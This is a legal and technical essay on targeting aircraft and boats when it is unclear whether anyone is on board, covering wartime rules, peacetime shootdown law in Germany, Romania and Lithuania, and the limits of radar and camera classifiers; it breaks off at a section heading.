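A rule like this also depends on how hard people look for information. Sari (2026) still cites the July 2023 edition, but since then the Pentagon has cut key staff who worked on protecting civilians, scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work, according to Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*. A commander can judge in good faith with little information, and will do so more often if fewer people are collecting it.

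### Aircraft and ships

Most of the targets here are aircraft or vessels, which the protocol covers only partly. Under Article 49(3), its rules on attacks apply to air and sea warfare that may affect civilians on land, and otherwise leave the older law of air and naval warfare unchanged. The rules cover shooting down a drone over a city because the wreckage may hit someone. Article 57(4) requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses in fighting over open water, but not the detailed steps that apply on land.

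Two groups of experts have written manuals that fill in much of the detail. They are not treaties, but military lawyers use them as restatements of existing law. The HPCR manual of 2009, named after the Harvard research programme that organised it, covers air and missile warfare. Under it, forces must take all feasible precautions to verify that an aircraft in flight is a military objective before attacking it, using the best means available given how immediate the threat is. The manual suggests looking at the aircraft, calling it by radio, and checking its transponder codes, its heat, radar and electronic signatures, and its height, speed, track and formation. Air traffic controllers may also know what it is. These checks are meant to establish what the aircraft is and whom it belongs to, but a pilot who gets close enough to see a cockpit may also see whether anyone is in it.

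The San Remo Manual of 1994 sets similar rules for naval warfare. Attackers must do everything feasible to limit attacks to military objectives. Small coastal fishing boats are exempt from attack as long as they only fish, submit to inspection and obey orders to stop. If it is doubtful whether an exempt vessel or aircraft is contributing to military action, the attacker must presume that it is not. Under the manual, states should also keep warships informed about civil flights nearby, including their routes, transponder codes, passengers and cargo. This is one of the few provisions in these rules that cover who is on board, and it depends on someone filing the information in advance.

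The air manual's definition of military aircraft includes aircraft that a crew controls remotely or programs before takeoff, so a drone and a fighter have the same status. The naval definition of a warship refers to a crew, and lawyers argue about whether a drone boat can qualify. The answer affects which vessels may exercise a navy's wartime rights, such as capturing merchant ships. The enemy may sink a navy's drone boat in either case.

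### Four doubtful targets

As written, the presumptions concern civilian status, not whether anyone is present. Whether the two questions stay separate in practice depends a good deal on the target.

An aircraft that has certainly come from an enemy air base may be either a piloted fighter or a large drone. Distinction, the duty to attack only military targets, permits an attack in both cases because either aircraft is a military objective by nature. This uncertainty therefore doesn't trigger a presumption. Harm to the pilot doesn't count in the proportionality assessment, though harm to anyone in the town where the wreckage might fall does. An attacker who thought there was a fifty-fifty chance that a pilot was aboard could lawfully fire without trying to find out.

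The pilot would still be protected after surrendering or bailing out. Aircrew who want to surrender should make their intention clear, for instance by radio on a distress frequency. Flying home in a damaged aircraft doesn't count as surrender. A weapon that classified the aircraft as a drone might not check for a surrender signal or a parachute. The law doesn't require certainty about whether anyone is in the cockpit before firing, but wrongly assuming it is empty could lead to an unlawful attack a few seconds later.

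A light aircraft that may be a drone is a much harder case. Suppose a slow, propeller-driven aircraft is approaching a city in wartime and doesn't answer the radio. It could be a family in a private plane or an attack drone with a similar engine. The two can even share an airframe, since Ukraine has converted A-22 sport planes into long-range attack drones. Evidence that someone is on board is evidence that the aircraft is civilian, so a sensor that could detect a pilot would also help with the legal question. That evidence isn't conclusive, because Ukraine has also used crewed Yak-52 training planes to shoot down drones, and these would be military targets.

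If the attacker knows the contact is a light aircraft of a type civilians normally fly, the presumption applies and someone has to find evidence of military use before firing. The attacker can't use proportionality to weigh the possible deaths of a family on board against the damage an attack drone would do, because proportionality only applies to attacks on military objectives. If the plane is a family's, attacking it is forbidden however much the attacker hoped to gain. The law regulates how sure the attacker must be, and on Sari's sliding scale the required certainty depends on both the possible deaths of the family and the possible deaths in the city. The sliding scale thus brings back some of the weighing that a strict separation between proportionality and the ban on attacking civilians would exclude.

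The third target is a small boat that may carry fishermen, moving slowly through a strait where the enemy has been laying mines with sea drones. If it looks like an ordinary fishing boat, the attacker must presume that it is one. If the attacker sees it dropping mines, the boat is a military objective whether or not it has a crew. Any civilians laying the mines are taking a direct part in hostilities and lose their protection while they do so. Civilians on board for another reason, perhaps because the enemy seized the boat with them in it, keep their protection, and the attacker must count expected harm to them in the proportionality assessment.

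Here the doubt about occupancy does affect the legal calculation. If there is a 20% chance that five such fishermen are on board, the expected loss is one civilian life. The legal test concerns harm that "may be expected" and doesn't prescribe this arithmetic, but an attacker who counted no civilian loss because the boat was probably empty would be ignoring a foreseeable one. An expected loss of one life would rarely be excessive compared with preventing a minefield in a busy strait, but it might be excessive if the boat had dropped its last mine and was heading home.

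Finally, an uncrewed navy vessel might have a rescued, wounded pilot on board, as could have happened with the American drone boats off Oman. The boat is still an enemy military vessel, but the pilot is now protected from attack. The Second Geneva Convention treats a forced landing at sea from an aircraft as a shipwreck, and under Additional Protocol I shipwrecked people remain protected during their rescue as long as they refrain from hostile acts.

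It is unclear whether firing at the boat amounts to attacking the pilot. If nobody could reasonably have known about the rescue, the attack is probably lawful, because Article 41 depends on what the attacker recognises or should recognise. If an operator watched the pilot being hauled aboard and fired anyway, it would be hard to claim that the boat was the only target. An autonomous weapon might fall between these cases if its camera records someone climbing aboard but its software has no category for passengers. "Should be recognized" is an objective standard, so it would be a poor excuse that the designers gave the weapon no way to recognise what its camera had recorded.

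The ordinary proportionality rule doesn't protect the pilot, who is not a civilian. In its 2016 commentary on the First Geneva Convention, the ICRC argued that attackers should also count harm to wounded soldiers, since it would be strange to protect them less than healthy civilians. This argument is attractive, but the rule as written in the protocol mentions only civilians, and not all states accept the ICRC's view.

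The boat might be protected if the navy had made it a medical transport. The protocol allows temporary medical transports, but they must do only medical work during the assignment, and they should carry the red cross or another recognised emblem so that the enemy can identify them. An unmarked surveillance boat that broke off a patrol to collect a pilot would have trouble qualifying, as would a ground robot that hauls ammunition in the morning and wounded soldiers in the afternoon.

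### Before launch or at the moment of the strike

These examples assume that someone considers the target just before the attack. With an autonomous weapon, the last human decision may come hours earlier. Suppose a commander launches a loitering munition at 3 a.m. to search for enemy drone boats. At 4 a.m. one of the boats picks up a pilot, and at 4:30 the munition finds that boat. The law requires verification of the target, but lawyers disagree about when that has to happen and who, or what, can do it.

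The ICRC holds that the commander must assess the lawfulness of every possible strike before activating the weapon, across the whole area and period in which it operates. It reasons that only people can determine whether an attack is lawful, and no person is choosing the targets after activation. On this view, each attack begins at activation, much as some rules on mines apply from the moment someone lays them. The commander at 3 a.m. therefore has to allow for foreseeable changes, which would now include a rescue. The only realistic way to do so is to limit the weapon's targets, area and operating time, and the ICRC wants a treaty to require those limits.

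The ICRC accepts that advance instructions are not sufficient precautions on their own, and that an attacker must do everything feasible to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. It therefore wants a person to supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off.

Sari argues that the ICRC has misunderstood what has to be verified. Article 57 refers to "the objectives to be attacked", which he takes to mean the particular things the weapon will hit, not the class they belong to. Even if rocket launchers are military objectives, that doesn't show that the shape in front of the sensor is a rocket launcher and not a lorry. International judges have reasoned in a similar way. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb commander during the siege of Sarajevo, the appeals chamber looked at who had been targeted in each incident and refused to judge attacks by the general character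 of the districts they hit.

At 3 a.m. there is no particular boat to check, so Sari concludes that the commander cannot complete the duty to verify at activation, and that the duty continues until the weapon has selected a target. He thinks that if only a person may make the legal assessment, and no person can make it before there is a target, then no autonomous weapon can ever be used lawfully. The ICRC doesn't believe that, so Sari thinks it should give up the claim that machines may never carry out any part of the assessment.

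Sari's reading of "the objectives to be attacked" is persuasive, but the ICRC has an answer to the dilemma. Sari himself stresses that the law requires commanders to do everything feasible and doesn't guarantee a result. A commander who allows a ship's gun to fire only at objects approaching at missile speed, for two minutes, in a sector with no air traffic, may have done everything feasible beforehand. The commander hasn't seen the particular missile, but nothing else is likely to be there. This answer is much weaker for a munition that searches for boats to attack over several hours, because the commander cannot rule out that one of them will take on a passenger.

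For the pilot, the two positions differ less in practice than they seem to. Both would fault a commander who checked at 3 a.m. that drone boats are military and did nothing more. The ICRC would want tighter limits and a supervisor, and Sari would want a competent check at 4:30. They disagree about whether a check done by software can satisfy the law.

### Which parts of verification a machine could do

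Sari divides verification into four elements. Someone must gather information about a possible target, assess how reliable it is, decide whether the target is legally a military objective, and confirm that the target about to be hit is the one examined in the earlier steps. He calls the last element individuation.

He uses the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that dives onto enemy radars, to show how people and machines can share this work. Before launch, people decide that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets, store the signals such radars give off and set how close a match must be. The munition then detects signals, compares them with the stored ones and selects a particular radar. If the radar stops transmitting, the attack is aborted. This delegates fairly little to the munition, because the signal it detects is the same feature that makes the object a target.

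Sari's other example is modelled on the SPICE-250, a guided bomb that recognises targets from camera images. He imagines such a system searching for several kinds of vehicle and choosing among them. It would rely on visual features it has learned to associate with a military vehicle, and its reliability would depend on how well those features match the legal category. He also worries that systems that adjust their own target profiles might in effect change the legal decision a person made before launch.

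Both examples concern what the target is. The four elements apply rather differently when the doubt is about who is inside. A machine can gather information about occupancy if its sensors pick up anything relevant. It can assess how reliable that information is if someone has tested it on comparable cases, including occupied examples of platforms that are usually empty. On Sari's account, the law does not bar machines from either task, and the ICRC also accepts that machines may do technical work.

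Legal characterisation is harder. Before launch, a person can decide that an enemy navy's drone boats are military objectives, and that decision will still be correct at 4:30. But it doesn't cover the pilot, who wasn't there at launch. To protect the pilot, the munition would have to detect a person and then either identify that person as wounded or shipwrecked or apply an instruction to treat anyone aboard as protected. A machine that can detect people could apply that instruction. Working out whether a figure on deck is a casualty or part of a boarding party takes the kind of contextual judgement that the ICRC thinks a general target profile cannot capture.

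Individuation can even give false reassurance. Suppose the munition had instead found the boat at 3:30, before the rescue, and tracked it without interruption. At 4:30 it would correctly confirm that this was the same boat, although a pilot was now on board. A system could therefore carry out all four elements properly for the vessel and still kill a protected person, if nobody had required it to verify whether people were present.

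Sari argues that a machine can apply the presumption that an object is civilian without experiencing doubt, by holding fire whenever its confidence is below the required level. Critics reply that words like "doubt" and "recognize" assume a human mind. A more immediate problem for occupancy is that this presumption would not stop the attack if the munition correctly identified the boat as military with 99% confidence. The munition's confidence about whether a pilot is aboard is a separate number, and the protocol's rules on doubt don't specify how to use it.

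The duty to do everything feasible still applies, and it can require a human check. Sari accepts that, other things being equal, a person must be involved if they could verify the target more reliably than the machine, unless the delay would destroy the value of the attack. A munition with fuel for another hour and a working radio link usually has time to send a picture to an operator, but a ship's gun with four seconds left does not. Sari also describes a system that breaks off whenever it meets a legal question it can't handle. In the case of the boat at 4:30, such a system could leave alone any vessel that had recently stopped beside wreckage. The attacker would then lose some lawful targets, including boats that had stopped only to take a look.

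## Peacetime law on shooting down aircraft with people on board

In wartime, an attacker may shoot down an enemy fighter without finding out whether a pilot is in it. Outside armed conflict, whether a state may fire often depends on whether a person is on board. Several European states have given their armed forces powers against drones that they would not have against an aircraft full of passengers. These rules make it more important to know who is on board, but few specify how to find out.

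### Article 3 bis of the Chicago Convention

On 1 September 1983, a Korean Air Lines Boeing 747 flying from New York to Seoul strayed into prohibited Soviet airspace because of a navigational error. A Soviet fighter shot it down, killing all 269 people on board. Eight months later, the assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, agreed to amend its founding treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944.

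ICAO's *Protocol relating to an amendment to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1984) added article 3 bis, which forbids states to use weapons against civil aircraft in flight. A state that intercepts a civil aircraft must not endanger it or the people on board. The state may order an intruding aircraft to land, and the aircraft must obey. If the pilot ignores the order, the protection still applies, and the state may not use weapons to enforce the order. The article provides for severe penalties in the aircraft's home country.

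The ban doesn't mention people, so read literally it protects an empty civil aircraft as much as an occupied one. *The legality of countering potential threats posed by drones* (Kurtpınar and Scott, 2024) points out that ICAO's manual on remotely piloted aircraft applies the article to drones. The protocol's preamble gives a narrower reason for the ban, the safety of the people on board. A state that shot down a foreign delivery drone might therefore breach the wording without harming anyone the drafters wanted to protect.

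The convention covers only civil aircraft, so it doesn't protect a military attack drone. Article 3 bis also leaves states' rights under the UN Charter untouched, including self-defence against an armed attack. Some lawyers rely on this clause to argue that a state may shoot down a hijacked airliner heading for a city, though others dispute whether an attack by criminals counts as an armed attack. Under article 89, the convention doesn't restrict states in wartime or states that have declared a national emergency and notified ICAO.

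Lawyers also disagree about how far the ban extends beyond the treaty. By February 2024, 156 of the convention's 193 parties had accepted the amendment. Kurtpınar and Scott think it restates customary law and so also binds the other 37. In *ICAO and the Use of Force Against Civil Aerial Intruders*, Augustin (1998) argued that the article is ambiguous and does not match custom exactly, because custom allows force in exceptional circumstances. Under either view, it should be illegal to shoot down an airliner that has merely lost its way.

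By contrast, as many as five South American countries have passed laws since the early 1990s authorising deadly force against civilian aircraft suspected of carrying drugs, even though those aircraft normally have a pilot. In 2001, Peru's air force mistook a missionary family's floatplane for a drug flight and shot it down, killing a woman and her baby daughter.

### The German judgment of 2006

The Chicago Convention does not cover purely domestic flights, so a country's own law governs what it may do to an airliner hijacked on one. Germany faced this problem on a smaller scale in January 2003, when an armed man hijacked a light aircraft, circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. He turned out to be confused and acting alone, and he landed after the authorities met his demands.

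Parliament passed the Aviation Security Act, dated January 2005, partly in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Section 14(3) let the armed forces shoot down an aircraft if the circumstances indicated that someone meant to use it to kill people and shooting it down was the only way to avert the danger. Only the defence minister or a deputy could give the order. The air force first had to observe the aircraft and try to warn and redirect it, then try lesser measures such as forcing it to land or firing warning shots.

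Six people challenged the law, arguing that they flew often and might one day be on such an aircraft. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* declared section 14(3) void for two reasons. One concerned the division of powers, because the law treated a shootdown as disaster relief and the constitution did not let the armed forces use military weapons for that. The other concerned the passengers and crew.

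German law can limit the right to life, but the constitution makes human dignity inviolable. The state violates a person's dignity by treating them as a mere object. The passengers on a hijacked aircraft cannot escape or influence what happens to them. The court reasoned that if the state shot down the aircraft to protect others, it would treat the passengers as objects, as the hijackers already had, because it would be using their deaths as a means of rescue and deciding on its own whether they live.

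The court then considered the arguments for firing. It dismissed as an "entirely preposterous fiction" the idea that people consent to the risk of being shot down when they board a plane. It also rejected the argument that the passengers were about to die anyway, because dignity does not depend on how long someone has left to live, and because in practice nobody could be sure they would die. It refused to regard the passengers as part of the weapon. It left open whether citizens might owe their lives to a state whose existence was under attack, because a hijacking does not threaten the state's existence.

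The hardest argument to answer is that the state also has a duty to protect the people on the ground. The court accepted this duty but held that the state may fulfil it only by constitutional means, which do not include killing innocent passengers. Its reasoning applies even if holding fire would lead to more deaths than shooting. Anyone who thinks the number of deaths should matter will find this hard to accept, although the court's doubts about the facts weaken the case for firing even on that view.

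Those doubts came largely from pilots and cabin crew. Vereinigung Cockpit, a pilots' association, told the court that an interceptor can approach a suspicious aircraft only to a limited extent, and that its crew would learn little about events on board even in perfect weather. The hijackers' intentions would generally remain a guess until the end. A cabin crew union added that messages would have to go from the cabin to the cockpit and then to the ground, while the situation on board could change within seconds. The court found these accounts plausible. It concluded that the state could not authorise the deliberate killing of innocent people, especially on such uncertain information.

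### Empty aircraft and aircraft with only attackers

The court saw no problem of dignity in shooting down an aircraft that is unmanned or has only the attackers on board. It thought this obvious for unmanned aircraft. In the attackers' case, the state is holding them responsible for what they have chosen to do, and they can save themselves at any time by turning away or landing. Even in these cases, the state has to consider people whom the wreckage might hit. The court struck down all of Section 14(3) only because of the problem with military weapons.

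The judgment gives two answers to what the state must know before it treats an aircraft as one of these cases, and the difference matters for a system that can't tell who is on board. In one passage, the court refers to situations in which it "can be reliably established" that only criminals are on board. In another, it considers an aircraft with "no indications that uninvolved people are on board" and attributes the remaining uncertainties to the attackers, who caused them. The absence of any sensor detection could meet the second standard but not the first.

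The stricter standard fits the court's reasoning better. It makes sense to hold attackers responsible for uncertainty about their own motives, since they can clear it up by landing. Undetected passengers didn't create the uncertainty about their presence and can't resolve it, and they have the same dignity as passengers visible at the window. The looser standard also gives states a reason to investigate less, because a state that looked less carefully would find fewer indications of passengers.

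### Germany's 2026 drone law

After the judgment, German law still allowed the armed forces to fire warning shots and to force aircraft away or make them land, but not to fire at a drone in support of the police. The military could defend its own sites against drones of any origin, according to the Bundestag's research service. In 2012, the constitutional court relaxed its position and allowed the armed forces to use military weapons in disasters of catastrophic proportions. That left room for a new law, and the government had a reason to write one when drone sightings rose after Russia invaded Ukraine.

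Section 15a of Germany's Aviation Security Act now allows the armed forces to use weapons or other means against unmanned aircraft ("unbemannte Luftfahrzeuge") to prevent an especially grave accident. The federal government proposed the section in its *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes* (2025). The lower house adopted the bill unchanged on 26 February 2026, according to the Bundestag's *Zweites Gesetz zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes* (2026). The governing conservatives and Social Democrats voted for it, as did the far-right AfD, according to Reuters' *Germany expands military powers to fight drones* (2026). The upper house let it pass on 6 March.

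The government's explanatory notes add two conditions that are not in the wording of section 15a. The circumstances must indicate that someone means to use the drone against human life or a critical facility, and force must be the only way to stop it. Both conditions already appeared in a January 2025 draft, the *Formulierungshilfe Luftsicherheitsgesetz* (2025). Section 15a does, however, require the armed forces to choose proportionate measures.

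The amendment also removes safeguards. The defence ministry can now delegate the decision to deploy the armed forces in a regional emergency, which previously lay with the minister. More importantly, the notes explain that the older duty in section 15(1) to observe an aircraft and try to warn and redirect it first does not apply to force under section 15a. Once someone has classified an aircraft as unmanned, the law therefore no longer requires the steps most likely to reveal that it has a pilot on board. Warning an aircraft that really is unmanned makes little sense, though its operator might respond.

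Similarly, Article 29a of Bavaria's police law (Gesetze Bayern, *PAG*) lets police use force against unmanned aircraft and unmanned vehicles if other methods would be hopeless or much harder. They may skip the warning if it would defeat the purpose of the measure.

Section 15a doesn't define "unmanned". EU aviation rules use the word for aircraft that fly without a pilot on board, which would include the pilotless air taxis that Kurtpınar and Scott expect to carry passengers. A soldier who fired at an occupied air taxi might therefore be within the wording of section 15a. The constitutional court's reasoning would still forbid it, since the court found the unmanned case obvious because no people were on board. The safest reading is that "unmanned" in section 15a means that nobody is on board.

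American law has the same gap. Destroying an aircraft is generally a federal crime, but a 2018 law lets the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security destroy unmanned aircraft that threaten certain protected sites. An aircraft is legally unmanned if no one inside or on it could directly intervene in its operation. A safety pilot with working controls would therefore make it crewed, but a passenger without controls or a casualty strapped to a cargo drone would not.

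### Drones over Romania and Latvia

A 2025 Romanian law lets the armed forces shoot down drones that enter the country's airspace illegally in peacetime, depending on the threat and the risk to people and property. Pressure to use the law grew in May 2026, when a drone hit an apartment building in Galați and injured two people. JURIST's *Romania dispatch* (2026) calls this the first time a Russian drone had injured Romanian civilians in a densely populated area.

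Romania shot down a drone for the first time on 24 July, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Romania shoots down drone in airspace incursion for first time*. Radar detected it over the Black Sea at 9:30 a.m., and a Romanian F-16 destroyed it at about 11 a.m. The pilots reported that it looked like a Shahed, the Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia uses. President Nicușor Dan said the pilot could fire without risk because the area below was uninhabited, and the pieces fell in a wheat field.

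The army's chief of staff still didn't know where the drone had come from or what it was for. A French jet had also shot down a drone over Latvia on 8 June. Sytas and Laizans (2026), in *French jet on NATO mission shoots down drone in Latvian airspace*, quote a French spokesperson who called the target an unidentified drone, and report that NATO command made the final decision. The previous month, a Romanian jet had shot down a drone over Estonia that probably belonged to Ukraine, which NATO supports.

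In these peacetime cases, the forces were willing to fire at a drone without knowing whose it was, and even at a friendly country's drone. They could accept that uncertainty because destroying the wrong drone would kill nobody on board. This reasoning holds only if the object is a drone.

### The Lithuanian ultralight

In November 2026, Lithuania's army chief, Raimundas Vaikšnoras, said on the radio that a fighter had nearly fired that spring on an ultralight, a very light aircraft with one or two seats. According to Daily Baltic's *Lithuanian fighter nearly fired on ultralight, army chief says* (2026), the military was close to firing when it discovered that the aircraft had entered Lithuanian airspace.

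Vaikšnoras said that peacetime rules require visual identification, by a camera or a fighter crew, before anyone destroys a target. He said this is needed to tell a threat from birds or from someone in a balloon, an ultralight or a paraglider. Since the incident, the army and the country's air navigation company have improved their procedures for closing airspace quickly, which should mean fewer people in the air when the military is looking for drones. But a pilot who misses a closure announcement will be flying where the military least expects anyone, and visual identification may be the only protection left.

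If Lithuania used an automated air defence system, radar alone would not be enough to satisfy this rule, however high the system's confidence level. An ultralight can fly as low and as slowly as an attack drone, so a radar track with those features is weak evidence that nobody is on board. The system would need an image, and it would have to confirm that the image showed the object it was about to hit. If a drone and an ultralight were flying near each other, the system could correctly identify the drone in the image but hit the ultralight.

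The system would also have to identify a drone positively. Failing to find a pilot would not be enough, because a blurred shape with no visible person in it could be almost anything. The system would therefore have to hold fire whenever it could not tell, which would let some real drones through. Low cloud, which Vaikšnoras mentioned as a problem for interceptor equipment in Lithuania, would probably make such cases common.

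How much the image has to show depends on the type of aircraft. A Shahed is too small to carry a pilot, so recognising the type is enough to establish that it is empty. An A-22 may or may not have a pilot, because it is a sport plane that Ukraine has also converted into a long-range drone. Several Ukrainian drones have strayed into the Baltic states, so an A-22 over Lithuania could be a stray weapon or a private flight. Even after identifying the type, the system would have to see into the cockpit or refer the decision to a person.

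A pilot might also try to show that the aircraft is harmless. The German court relied on this possibility when it allowed force against aircraft with only attackers on board, and an order to land under article 3 bis gives a pilot a similar chance. A fighter crew can fly alongside, signal and watch for a response. An automated system on the ground would need a warning that an ultralight pilot without a working radio would notice, and it would have to recognise turning away or descending to land as a response. A lack of response would prove little, because a drone and a pilot who hasn't noticed the warning would behave the same way.

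It is less clear whether software may identify the aircraft. Vaikšnoras accepts cameras, but a camera can send its picture to an officer or a classifier, and "visual identification" has traditionally meant that a person looks. The Romanian military had about an hour and a half between the first radar contact and the shot, which makes it difficult to justify firing before a person has looked at the picture.

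## What sensors can and cannot show about who is on board

A sensor several kilometres from an aircraft rarely detects the people in it. It detects the aircraft, and a person or a computer then identifies the type and assumes that it carries the number of people normal for that type. That assumption is safe for a Shahed, which has no room for a pilot, but not for anything that only sometimes carries people.

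### From signal to occupancy

The inference has four steps, and each can fail in its own way.

| Step | Conclusion | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Something is there | The object is too small, low or distant to detect, or the reading comes from a bird, a wave or the ground |
| Track | A series of readings comes from one moving object | The system joins readings from two objects, or loses one and picks up another |
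| Type | The object is, say, a helicopter or a Shahed | Two types give similar readings, or the system has no label for this type |
| Occupancy | An object of this type has people on board, or doesn't | The type operates both ways, or someone is aboard who normally wouldn't be |

Mistakes carry forward, so recognising the type correctly is no help if the picture and the radar track belong to different objects.

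The last two steps can be written as a weighted average over the types that the object might be:

P(crewed | signal) = Σ P(crewed | type) × P(type | signal)

Suppose a slow contact has an 80% chance of being a light aircraft and a 20% chance of being an attack drone with no cockpit, and half the light aircraft in the area have someone on board. The chance that someone is on board the contact is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. Now suppose a better sensor identifies the type with certainty. The chance falls to zero if the contact is the drone, but rises to 50% if it is a light aircraft, which leaves more uncertainty about whether anyone is on board than there was before.

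The formula assumes that the signal gives information about occupancy only by indicating the type. This is nearly true of a radar echo but false of a photograph sharp enough to show a head in the cockpit, so a close look is much more useful than another distant reading.

### Signals that a platform sends about itself

Military aircraft carry identification-friend-or-foe (IFF) equipment. A radar station or another aircraft sends a coded signal, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft sends back a coded reply. A correct reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly. A missing reply is much harder to interpret, because the aircraft could be an enemy, a civilian aircraft without the military equipment, or a friendly aircraft whose transponder is broken, switched off or wrongly set. Large military drones carry transponders too, so even a correct reply doesn't show that a pilot is on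 board.

Civil transponders work in a similar way. They reply to air traffic control with a four-digit code and usually the aircraft's height, and newer ones add a permanent address that a controller can use to look up the individual aircraft. Many also broadcast their position and a category, and one of the categories is for uncrewed aircraft. But a technician normally sets the category when installing the equipment, and it stays the same whoever is on board. Weather hardly affects the signals, but they need a clear line of sight, so their range is several hundred kilometres for a high-flying aircraft and much less for a low one.

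How much a missing transponder signal shows depends on where the aircraft is. In airspace where every aircraft must have a working transponder, an aircraft without a signal is unusual. Over farmland, it may be a glider or an ultralight, many of which have no transponder and don't need one. The missing signal doesn't indicate in either case that no one is on board.

Ships have an equivalent, the Automatic Identification System, which broadcasts a vessel's identity, position, course and speed over tens of kilometres, or further by satellite. International rules require it on passenger ships and larger cargo ships, but not on warships or most small fishing boats. The standard includes an optional message for the number of people on board. Of these signals, this message comes closest to showing whether anyone is on board, but somebody has to enter the number and keep it current.

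American and European rules require many small drones to broadcast their identity, their position, and the location of their operator or take-off point by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. A receiver may pick this up from a few hundred metres or a few kilometres away. A genuine broadcast is good evidence that an aircraft is a drone, but the lack of one is very weak evidence that a pilot is on board, since an army has no reason to fit the equipment to an attack drone.

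A sensible spoken reply over the radio shows that a person is in control of an aircraft, but that person may not be on board. The remote pilots of large drones also talk to air traffic controllers, often through a radio on the drone itself, and may be on another continent.

### Radar

Radar sends out radio waves and measures the echo, so the object doesn't have to transmit anything. Radar also works in darkness and most weather. The echo's delay gives the object's distance, and the shift in frequency gives its speed towards or away from the radar. Many air-defence radars also measure height.

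The strength of a radar echo depends on an object's shape, material and viewing angle as well as its size. Detection range falls slowly as echoes weaken, so an object that reflects a ten-thousandth as strongly can still be detected at a tenth of the distance if nothing else changes. For low-flying objects, the curve of the Earth often limits range more. Braun and Hegyi (2026), in *UAV and UFB Detection Capability of an L-Band Long-Range Air Surveillance Radar*, calculated that a radar with a published range of 470 km would have a line of sight to objects 60 to 140 metres up only within about 55 to 71 km. They also point out that birds can match small drones in height, speed and strength of echo. An operator therefore can't conclude that the sky is empty because the radar detects nothing, or that an object is too small to carry a person because its echo is weak.

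An object's track can occasionally rule out a living occupant before anyone has identified its type. Fighter pilots can withstand about nine times the force of gravity for short periods, and many missiles turn several times harder than that. But missiles can also fly straight, so the absence of a hard turn doesn't indicate that a pilot is on board.

Radar can also detect turning rotors and propellers. As the blades turn, parts of them move towards the radar and parts move away, which adds a repeating pattern to the echo called micro-Doppler modulation. A bird's flapping wings produce a different pattern. AlQahtani and Mohamed (2026), in *Modular Performance Analysis of a Cascaded TDM-MIMO FMCW Radar*, simulated a short-range radar with a simple classifier. When the signal was strong, the classifier recognised birds more than 95% of the time, but it told three kinds of drone apart only about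 63% of the time. Noise hides the pattern as distance increases, as *A Classification Recognition Method of UAVs and Birds* explains, so a missing pattern may mean only that the object is far away. Even a clear pattern doesn't show whether anyone is on board, because a light aircraft's propeller turns the same way whether a pilot or a computer controls the throttle.

Simulations leave out much of what makes the real task hard. In *Radar UAV/Bird Trajectory Feature Classification Based on TCN-Transformer*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 9,949 real tracks from a military counter-drone radar, with cameras to confirm what each object was. Their classifier distinguished drones from birds using measurements such as speed, height and changes of direction from the first five points of a track, or about ten seconds of tracking. It recognised 80% of the drones and mistook 3.15% of the birds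 for drones.

Those rates fit a test with 40 drones and 571 birds, in which the classifier found 32 of the drones and mislabelled 18 birds as drones. More than a third of the objects it labelled as drones were birds, because birds were so much more common. Watching for 20 seconds raised the share of drones recognised to 84%, but watching for 30 seconds lowered it to 77%. Fewer tracks lasted that long, and the percentages correspond to 31 of 37 drones and 27 of 35. With numbers that small, the drop is weak evidence that watching longer makes recognition worse.

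The bigger limitation for judging occupancy is that the classifier had only two labels, drone and bird. The drones were all commercial models from two manufacturers. An ultralight with a pilot aboard would have been labeled as either a drone or a bird.

### Thermal and visible cameras

Thermal cameras measure the infrared radiation that objects give off, so they work at night, although fog and rain reduce their range. They usually can't detect a pilot's body heat through a canopy, because glass and acrylic block the long-wave infrared that many of these cameras use. The camera records the temperature of the canopy instead. Armour hides a tank crew in much the same way. Thermal cameras are far better at finding people in the open, such as fishermen on a deck or a casualty lying on a ground robot.

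Visible light does pass through a canopy, but the camera then needs daylight, clear air and high resolution. Raghavan, Rao and Selvi (2026), in *AVID*, compiled 32,040 pairs of visible and infrared images of birds and drones, taken by surveillance cameras on the ground. About 68% of the targets were only 8 to 16 pixels across, a size at which the outline and texture that distinguish a drone from a bird are often lost. A light aircraft is much bigger, but it looks just as small from further away. If an aircraft with a ten-metre wingspan fills 16 pixels, each pixel covers more than 60 cm, and the pilot's head is smaller than one pixel. The image may be good enough to identify an aeroplane, but it would look the same with nobody in the seat. Not seeing a pilot is evidence that the seat is empty only if the camera would have shown a pilot who was there.

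Camera systems often fail to detect an aircraft at all. Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026), in *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, trained seven versions of a widely used image detector on thermal video and tested them on about 70,000 frames from other recordings. The version that missed the fewest drones missed 42%, and more than a third of its detections were false alarms. Another version, which they studied more closely, rarely raised a false alarm but missed 54%.

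The second detector missed 22% of drones in the sky scenes and 68% in the urban ones. It missed 38% when the drone stood out by temperature and 65% when the drone was about as warm as its surroundings. It also labelled aircraft as drones, and in one picture it did this while missing the real drone. These figures are for single frames. A system that follows an object through hundreds of frames has many more chances to find it, but the extra frames won't help much if the cause of the error, such as a warm building behind the drone, stays the same.

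Results from one camera may not carry over to another. In an extreme case of distribution shift, the same detector missed 99.9% of the drones when Lenhard and colleagues tested it on thermal images from a different research group. Those images used false colour and were taken from a flying drone, so several conditions had changed at once.

That second set of images came from *LRDDv3* (Peterson, Mayers and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of drones filmed up to 200 metres away. On its visible-light images, a detector did much better at higher resolution, scoring 0.82 out of 1 compared with 0.54 at low resolution. Some of this research has little to do with crewed aircraft, and *LRDDv3* contains 93,652 labelled drones but only 722 labelled aeroplanes.

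People can also be classified into categories assumed to be uncrewed. *BirdRecorder's AI on Sky* (2025) describes a camera system that protects birds of prey near wind turbines. It reached 98.2% accuracy across four classes, but from some angles it can mistake a paraglider for a bird. At a wind farm, that error might stop a turbine unnecessarily. It would be harmless in a weapon that ignored birds, but it would matter a great deal if it led a system to treat an area as free of people.

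### Combining sensors

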